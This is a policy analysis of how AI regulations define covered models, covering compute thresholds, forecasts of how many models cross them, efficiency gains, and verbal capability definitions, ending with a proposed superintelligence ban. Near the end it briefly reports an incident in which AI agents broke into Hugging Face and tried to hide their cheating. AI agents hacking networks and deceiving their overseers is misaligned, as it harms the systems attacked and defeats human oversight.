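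The argument about early measurement is the strongest of these. Outside checking is limited because several of the largest developers own their data centres, so no outside provider can report on them. The argument that developers must give up capability to evade a threshold holds better for large cuts in compute than for small ones. A developer who planned to use 1.05 × 10^25 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^24 with almost no loss of capability. This argument weakens further as training methods become more efficient.

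These flaws matter less if crossing the threshold has mild consequences. Heim and Koessler propose that it trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the choice of expensive safeguards be based on the test results. They would allow a few precautions from the start, such as protecting the model's weights, provided that regulators could lift them if they proved unnecessary. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before ordering a fuller study of the ecological risk.

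Most compute thresholds have stayed close to this role. Executive Order 14110 required reports, and the two state laws mainly require publication and reporting. The EU Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find, although what that involves depends on the model. The abandoned American rule on exporting model weights departed furthest from this role, because it attached a licence requirement directly to a threshold of 10^26 operations.

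### How many models cross the thresholds

A filter is useful only if it leaves a manageable number of models to examine. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. At the end of that month, only four models in Epoch AI's database exceeded 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how fast that number will grow.

The forecast starts with the total computation that companies will devote to AI, which it assumes will multiply by about 4.1 each year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one weighted three times as heavily. The forecast assumes that 40% of the total will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It divides this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% typically went to models within a factor of ten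 of the year's largest. It repeats the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, including the largest model's share of the total.

The table gives the middle result, with the range that contained 90% of the runs in brackets.

| Year | Above 10^25, total by year's end | Above 10^26, total by year's end | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
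| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside its predicted range. This is limited support because they had also used data from those years to build the model. They also note that the database includes only notable models, so the middle estimates are probably somewhat low. However, the count includes some models that the EU Act doesn't cover, such as those available only in China.

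Epoch AI separately projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, similar to Kumar and Manning's 24, and that more than 200 would by the start of 2030. The first model above 10^26 in its data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

Actual counts support the forecast for 2025. Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year was 32 to 64 models above 10^25. Epoch AI lists 33, the newest from about the middle of the year, and names 22 others that might qualify. These counts are rough. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute was known.

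That list stops too early to test the forecast for 2026, and the remaining evidence is indirect. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. This fits the forecast, whose middle estimate rises by 32 models during the year. The article also reported that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold, despite calls from experts and governments. The Commission's AI Office began sending formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Zhang reports that more than 30 companies received them, but a company may have several models above the threshold or none. The Commission should have better figures, since developers must report their compute estimates to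 two significant digits.

If the forecast for 2026 is roughly right, a threshold that covered four models when legislators agreed on it now covers seventy or eighty. The wider coverage may still be justified, because a model does not become safer when competitors catch up. But it makes little sense to presume that all of these models are among "the most advanced", and the AI Office needs enough staff to examine them.

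### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning therefore also considered a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, about 15 new models would qualify each year through 2028. The difference from the fixed thresholds is smaller than their totals suggest, because those totals are cumulative and the figure of 15 covers only one year's releases. The middle estimate for new models above 10^25 rises from 32 per year in 2026 to 48 per year in 2028.

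The largest run in Epoch AI's list is Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26. A threshold set at one-tenth of that would be 4.6 × 10^25, and the 400-billion-parameter model would fall just below it. To apply such a rule, a developer has to know the size of a rival's training run, which the rival may keep secret. A regulator could solve this by announcing a figure and holding it for a fixed period. Kumar and Manning suggest three months as an example, though a company that plans a training run six months ahead would still have to guess the threshold.

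A moving threshold, like the top-ten ranking in China's draft export list, can stop covering a model merely because another model has overtaken it. It therefore works better in a law meant to direct a small agency's attention to the newest and least understood models than in a law aimed at a specific danger, such as help with making a biological weapon.

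## Why a fixed compute threshold loses track of capability

OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Its gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10^24, less than a quarter as many. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and the original GPT-4 scores 126. Yet only GPT-4, the weaker model, exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

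### How fast the requirement falls

A developer can reach the same test scores with fewer operations by improving its training methods, network design or data. An estimate from 2024, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) recounts, is that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. If an ability takes 10^26 operations today, three years brings 4.5 halvings:

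10^26 / 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24

A developer could then reproduce that ability with a model below both the EU threshold and the 10^26 that California and New York use.

The eight-month estimate may be too slow. In the newest estimate, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute requirement falls tenfold each year once post-training (the further training that follows the main run) is included. He gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. A threshold would last much longer at the low end of that range than at the high end.

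| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Needed after three years for what took 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Ho's low end) | 12 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 2.8 times (2024 estimate) | 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 3.6 months | 1 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 50 times (Ho's high end) | 2.1 months | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

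The last row is hard to believe over three years, because one A100 chip at full speed could do that much computation in about a month. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The estimates differ so much because the data are thin. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few tests stay hard enough to compare models released years apart. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and found that efficiency grew about 3× a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach a given test score. That is closer to what a drafter needs to know, because a threshold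 fails when somebody uses much less compute to repeat what a large model has already done. But the method fits lines to a handful of models, and Ho notes that it sometimes gives absurd results, such as 30,000× a year.

Ho also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gain. A tenfold yearly improvement would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. Better data probably accounts for much of the gain. Some methods also help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design and found it 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at larger scales, a group with a small cluster gains less from each advance than the headline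 rates imply. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, one ten-millionth of the EU threshold.

### Gains that hardly raise the count

Efficiency lowers the compute a developer needs for the main training run. Other methods add ability afterwards or bring it in from another model.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked, is the best-documented way to gain capability without more training compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company spends $200 million on the main training run and $2 million on post-training. With the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024, the company could get equal performance by spending the same $2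 million after a main run costing only $20 million. The EU counts the compute from both stages, but the total still falls by about nine-tenths.

Meta's models are a clearer case because outsiders know more about how Meta trained them. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Llama 4 Maverick took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used nine months earlier, yet it scored 134 to the older model's 128. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's drop in compute to be temporary, though, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. GPT-6 would then probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. A count that includes reinforcement learning should therefore regain some of its value as a measure of capability as developers use more compute for that stage.

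Distillation transfers abilities from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the compute. If the European Commission also counted the teacher's training compute, which it does not do, the threshold would cover too many models, because every student of a teacher above 10^25 FLOP would cross it, including one small enough to run on a phone.

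Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers, adds nothing to the training total. If a model breaks into a certain kind of server on 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which attempt will work, since a successful break-in is obvious. Longer reasoning also helps by letting the model check and correct its work. Using illustrative figures rather than measured ones, Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough inference compute.

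Adding inference to the legal total would not solve this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets a model read and write up to 100 million tokens during one simulated attack on a company network. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that is roughly 7 × 10^18 operations, or about two millionths of the operations used to train it. A popular service that drafts emails would therefore add far more to the total than a single attack would.

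Tools can also extend what a model can do without further training. A model that only writes text can suggest a command but not run it. If a program runs the command, returns the error message and saves notes, the same model can keep trying until something works. Customers often build such programs months after release, long after the developer has finished estimating compute.

Narrow biological models are a separate problem, because they may never need much compute. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of protein sequences would take about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, which is below even the 10^23 threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for such models. In Europe, it would not count as a general-purpose model. Drafters also know less about how quickly a biological threshold would go out of date, because the efficiency estimates above come from general-purpose language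 models.

### What the law counts, and who does the counting

Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, found that no existing threshold regime ties any duty to inference. It compares only the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and a voluntary British code, but the California and New York laws also set their thresholds in training compute. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if officials notice those models.

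*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's control software could tamper with them. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough.

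Even an honest outsider may be unable to calculate a model's training compute. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it withheld the number of parameters the model uses for each token, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The standard formula requires that number. In October, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes as the same base model with substantially more reinforcement learning. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index.

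### Missing small models and catching large ones

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made an influential early argument against compute thresholds in July 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarised her essay for policymakers. It pointed out that small models increasingly beat large ones, and that better data, fine-tuning and tools could make a model more capable without a matching rise in compute. Regulators might therefore examine large models that were no riskier than the small ones they ignored.

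Some of the evidence was weak. The primer compared models by their number of parameters, noting, for example, that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, but a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. It also expressed doubt that any existing model had reached the legal thresholds, although Epoch AI's database already listed four models above the EU threshold at the end of 2023. Cohere, as a developer, had an interest in the outcome. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 support Hooker's argument better than her own examples did.

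| Model | Released | Training compute | Capabilities Index | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No |

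Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 score the same within the margin of error, but Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have taken about nine times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

The EU threshold wrongly includes GPT-4, which is now far behind the most advanced models, and wrongly excludes Kimi K2.5. Including a weak model creates some paperwork and takes some of the regulator's time, but the developer can correct the error by showing that the model is weak. Nobody is likely to correct the exclusion of a capable model, because a regulator that relies on the threshold has no record of the model.

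Missing a capable model matters only if the model can do something dangerous, such as break into defended networks. A free copy of the original GPT-4 would alarm few people today. Training compute does not closely track dangerous abilities either. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights, so two models with nearly the same training compute may pose different risks. That reduction may not last once other people can retrain the model.

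### Whether the largest runs still get there first

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that new capabilities tend to appear first in the largest training runs. If so, a threshold would still give warning of each new danger, even if it later missed models that reached the same capability with less compute.

Taken literally, the reply is false. Grok 4 had by far the largest training run in the table, yet GPT-5 overtook it in capability within a month. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is below 10^26, so unless that estimate is about a third too low, the best model of August 2025 would not have crossed the threshold that California and New York now use. GPT-4.5 also disappointed for its size. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

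It is more accurate to say that models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP have kept reaching the same capability levels before models below it. GPT-5, for example, passed Kimi K2.5's score 173 days before Kimi K2.5 came out, so for this pair the threshold gave just under six months' warning.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provide more data on how long such a lead lasts. They are an imperfect test because some are very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well over 10^25 FLOP. But they show when the first developer of an ability no longer controls access to it.

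Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The gap may be wider than these figures, since developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers of closed models may also have stronger models that they have not released.

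The lag in hacking ability matters more for a safety rule. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. AISI has always found the most capable models to be closed, and it cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. This evidence shows that leading developers tend to reach new capabilities first, but it does not show that their largest training runs do, because they rarely publish their training compute.

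A threshold can therefore still support a duty to test and report, because a government that learns of a new hacking ability in a leading model has perhaps half a year to help hospitals and power companies repair their systems. But a threshold cannot keep that ability rare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

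### How rough a filter can be

The other reply is that a filter need not be exact. Ansari accepts this in part, and would keep training compute as a first screen while adding controls on how people use models. A closer review can clear a harmless large model that the screen catches, but a dangerous small model that falls below the threshold never gets that review. A first screen should therefore catch too many models rather than too few, provided that the duties it triggers are light.

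This makes it hard to fix a threshold by changing the number. The Closing Window proposes lowering the threshold whenever dangerous models come to need less compute. If Ho's best guess is right, keeping up for three years would mean lowering it from 10^26 to 10^23, which would cover at least 201 models that Epoch AI has already found. Other researchers cited by Ansari recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. The regulator would then no longer have to examine GPT-4, but by Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 would also fall below the threshold.

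One alternative is to define the group by performance instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Given the lags above, that would include K3.1 Pro, Ergo and GLM-5.3, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. But a developer could not be sure of its model's status until someone had tested it.

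## How laws describe dangerous capabilities in words

A law must describe a dangerous capability before a test can settle whether a model has it. Since 2023, drafters in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels have written several such descriptions, and a developer would need very different information to comply with each.

### Executive Order 14110: models that someone could "easily" modify

President Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with what it called a "dual-use foundation model". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces the definition, which has five conditions. A model had to meet all of them:

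1. Its developer trained it on broad data.
2. It generally learned by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of its own training data without labels from people.
3. It had "at least tens of billions of parameters".
4. People could apply it in a wide range of contexts.
5. It showed "high levels of performance", or "could be easily modified" to show them, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

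A developer can check the first four conditions from its own records, apart from minor ambiguities such as whether 12 billion parameters counts as "tens of billions". But requiring a model to meet all the conditions left a large gap. A protein-design model with 3 billion parameters would fail the third condition however much it helped someone build a pathogen.

The fifth condition concerns dangerous capabilities. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The words "such as" before the examples meant that other serious dangers counted too. The order did not say what a "high" level of performance should be compared with. For example, a model might find more flaws in a program than most programmers but fewer than a specialist's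 existing tools.

The phrase "could be easily modified" is even harder to apply, because it concerns what other people might do to the model later. Suppose a model refuses to plan a break-in, but anyone with its weights can remove the refusals for a few hundred dollars. Almost any reader would call that easy. If the same change takes a team of experts three months and $5 million, it is easy for an intelligence service but out of reach for most criminals. The definition did not specify a budget or level of skill. It also left open whether connecting a model to new tools counts as modifying it. Whether a model is covered can also change after release, since a cheaper retraining method could bring an old model under the definition without its developer doing anything.

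Still, the phrase had a good purpose. If a definition covers only what a model does as sold, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and then call it harmless. The order ruled out a similar excuse by stating that a model met the definition even if users received it with technical safeguards, so a developer would have had to judge the model without them.

Companies did not have to interpret the verbal definition to know whether to report. Biden told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and update them regularly, and a numerical placeholder applied until it did. The verbal definition served mainly to explain to officials what their numbers were for. Loose wording suits that purpose because officials have time to interpret it, and companies only need to read the resulting conditions.

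### SB 1047: a comparison with a model nobody had trained

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 included a description of capability in the test that companies would have to apply to decide whether a model was covered. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with less computing power if the amount was still large enough that the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as one trained above that threshold "in 2024".

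No model trained with more than 10^26 operations existed yet. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, and the first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data, Grok-3, came out in February 2025. A developer would therefore have had to estimate the performance of a model that nobody had built. Grok-3 could have served as a rough substitute, but it used 4.6 × 10^26 operations and drew on what xAI had learned by 2025.

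The bill called for comparison on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) "commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models. But once good models all score above 95% on a benchmark, a strong model and a much stronger one look "similar". General performance is also a poor measure of danger, since a model can be excellent at history and chemistry exams and poor at breaking into a server.

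The clause had one advantage over the wording in Biden's order. It depended on the performance that people would expect from a given amount of computing power, so a developer could at least try to determine before training whether the clause would apply to a model.

The clause's reach would have depended on how quickly training becomes more efficient. After two years, the threshold would have fallen to about 1.25 × 10^25 operations if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, or to 10^24 if it falls tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess. DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train, which is between the two thresholds, so its developer could not have known whether the clause applied without first settling how fast efficiency improves, which researchers still dispute.

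The reference to 2024 also meant that the clause would have covered more ordinary models each year, as it became cheaper to train models that matched the former frontier. That suits a law aimed at a fixed danger, but not one meant to single out the most advanced models.

After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with the $100 million cost floor. Developers would have calculated the cost using the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The law would have accepted a developer's reasonable assessment of the cost.

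A developer can calculate whether a model would have met the bill's compute and cost thresholds. At half their peak speed, Nvidia H100 chips take about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, a run just over the compute threshold costs about $112 million, which is above the $100 million cost floor, so the bill would have covered the model. At $1.50 an hour, the same run costs $84 million, and the bill would not have covered it. At 50 cents an hour, a model would have needed about 3.6 × 10^26 operations to qualify. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the cost floor made no difference at first, because training above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at the time. Over the years, though, changes in chip rental prices would have changed which models the bill covered, regardless of what those models could do.

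California's legislators thus replaced a test of capability, which nobody could apply with confidence, with one that was easy to apply but did not measure capability.

### The EU AI Act: matching "the most advanced" models

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, instead of being tied to a fixed year.

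Read strictly, that covers very few models, because a model in fifth place does not match the one in first. The number covered depends on how many models count as "the most advanced", which the Act does not specify. One company's model may also be best at programming while another's is best at biology, and the Act does not state whether a third model that equals the first only at programming would qualify. The date matters too, because a model that matches the leaders in March may be well behind them by December.

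The word "recorded" helps a little, because it suggests that a developer may rely on documented results instead of guessing what rivals have achieved in private. But companies test their models under different conditions, so two recorded scores are often hard to compare.

The EU Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also includes no dangers. It sets the level of performance relative to other models, so a model that equals the best at translation and mathematics qualifies even if it cannot hack anything. The Act leaves the dangers to later assessment. Biden's order, by contrast, listed dangers but did not specify how well a model had to perform.

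Most developers never have to interpret these words, because the presumption at 10^25 training operations usually determines whether their models are covered. The wording matters when a developer above that threshold argues that its model does not fit the description, and when the European Commission wants to designate a model below it. For designation, officials must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the European market, and its number of registered users. Only the criterion on reach includes a numerical threshold, which presumes high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

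The annex does not weight its criteria, so a developer cannot add them up into a score. A model with modest test scores and 50,000 business customers might or might not be designated. This uncertainty is less unfair to developers because the Commission must apply the criteria and issue a decision before a designated model's extra duties begin, so nobody can fine a developer for failing to predict the decision.

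### Executive Order 14409: a threshold that developers may not see

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), omits a description of the dangerous capabilities it covers. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, then determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

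A developer can tell from the order only that it concerns hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not be covered. A company has to ask whether its model is covered, and the order provides a way to do so. It required agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can have the government assess models still under development. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this section of it authorises a mandatory licence. It also directs officials to help users such as rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so developers of covered models can gain customers as well as face scrutiny.

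Keeping the test secret has advantages. A published test for hacking could show attackers which weaknesses worry the NSA most. Developers could train a model on the published tasks, which would raise its score without making it more dangerous, or train it to fail them. With a secret test, the NSA can also replace a task that has become too easy, or lower the threshold when a new technique appears, without a year of public rulemaking.

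Because the benchmark is not public, nobody outside the NSA can check whether it treats similar models alike. A large laboratory with cleared staff and contacts in Washington will find it easy to ask about its model, while a start-up may not realise that it has anything to ask about. Researchers have criticised compute thresholds for years for measuring the wrong thing, but they cannot tell whether this benchmark measures the wrong skill.

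Fair notice is a modest concern while the framework stays voluntary, because a company that misjudges its model breaks no rule. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. If officials based such a restriction, or a fine, on the classified score, they could punish a company for crossing a threshold it had no right to see. The NSA could publish a description of the skill, a few retired tasks and the required success rate and still keep much of the benefit of secrecy, just as examiners publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the questions secret until the day of the exam.

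### Void for vagueness

Under the "void for vagueness" doctrine, American courts can strike down a law that people cannot understand well enough to obey. The doctrine is based on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law.

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required builders on public projects to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality", with fines or jail for those who paid less. Employers in the same town paid different wages, and nobody could say where a locality ended, so the Court found that "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". A criminal law about "the most advanced" AI models would raise much the same problem, because several models lead the field and there is no agreed cutoff for which ones count.

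The vagueness doctrine is meant both to give people notice of what the law prohibits and to restrain officials, because a law that could cover almost anyone lets a prosecutor choose whom to pursue. That restraint matters a great deal in an industry with only a few leading companies, some of them on bad terms with the government in power.

Courts require more clarity from some laws than from others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's rule that shops needed a licence to sell goods "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice and ask officials what a rule means. It said they also tolerate more when penalties are civil rather than criminal, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. A law is also easier to defend if it punishes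 only people who knew what they were doing.

In practice, vague wording does less harm in a reporting duty than in a criminal law. A developer who is unsure whether a reporting duty applies can send in the report anyway, and an unnecessary report takes some staff time. But a developer who is unsure whether a project could lead to prison will probably drop it, even if the legislature never meant to forbid it.

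*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows how a trigger based on risk can fail in court. A federal law lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for certain crimes, including any that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was, rather than look at what the defendant had done. The Supreme Court held the clause void because it was unclear both how to estimate the risk and how much risk was enough. The Court did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a person's actual conduct. By that reasoning, a criminal law that uses "serious risk" is more likely to survive if the jury can examine what a particular model did than if it has to imagine what models of that kind might do.

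### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026 that combines the heaviest penalties of the five texts with some of the broadest language. It has not become law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom has the same aim.

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the American bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most fields. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

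To apply the first definition, a developer would need a list of all cognitive tasks to determine what "most" of them are. The result would depend on how the list divides the tasks. If arithmetic, algebra and geometry count as three tasks and "running a small business" counts as one, existing models do better than if running a business is split into fifty. The developer would also have to know which humans to compare the model with, because a system that beats the average adult at law, medicine and programming may still lose to a good lawyer, doctor or programmer. A company's own advertising might serve as evidence. A petition for the bill on Resistbot, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, cites the declaration by OpenAI's president that the world has entered the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

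The second definition describes a clear enough harm, but no developer can safely test whether a model meets it. A developer could only test parts of the ability, such as whether the model can copy itself to other computers, and then argue about whether those parts together amount to the full ability.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, was broader. It included systems that only match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could "easily" modify to do so, which repeats the hardest phrase in Biden's order. It also listed "undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity, a description that an effective disinformation campaign might meet.

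The bill also covers AI systems that fall short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of the six characteristics the bill lists, and deployment includes use inside a company. Schlangen quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more, and Schlangen mentions hacking as another.

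| Precursor characteristic | What a developer would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Whether automating one step, such as writing code, is enough, and how much faster is "greatly" |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | Whether one badly defended test machine counts |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Uplift compared with what: a textbook, a search engine or an older model |
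| Deceiving humans | Whether bluffing in a game counts, or only lying to the model's operators |
| Modifying its own functions | Whether an agent that rewrites its own saved instructions has done so |

If "could lead to" is a separate test, it covers nearly every advance in AI, since any improvement might be a step towards superintelligence. It also requires the sort of prediction that led the Supreme Court to strike down the clause in *Johnson*. If the phrase only introduces the six characteristics, the bill is easier to defend, because a jury could look at what a particular model had done. The meaning of "greatly accelerate" would still be open to much dispute, but courts regularly apply words of that kind.

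The bill defines its temporary measure much more precisely. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules. A developer can tell in advance whether the pause applies. The precursor ban would matter most for models already in use and those trained with less compute, which the pause would not cover. On a plain reading of "possess", the ban would also apply to a student who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the characteristics.

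Schlangen mainly objects that the bill's sponsors have described existing AI as having the forbidden characteristics. In announcing the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He grants that people could dispute whether current models "greatly" accelerate research. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. But he points out that "automate" has no similar qualifier to dispute.

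A press release is not a statute, and a court might read "automate the process" to mean the whole process, with no researchers left. But the objection does not depend only on the press release. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents that tried to hide their cheating. On those facts, at least one existing system had hacked a computer network and tried to deceive people.

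The same incident is the supporters' best evidence. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The Resistbot petition attributes a related argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who it says argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries only experts can judge, and that proof that a system is superintelligent may arrive too late for anyone to act on it. A ban that began only at superintelligence would be useless if the first such system could resist it. The ban therefore has to start earlier, which means it will cover some models that are not yet catastrophic.

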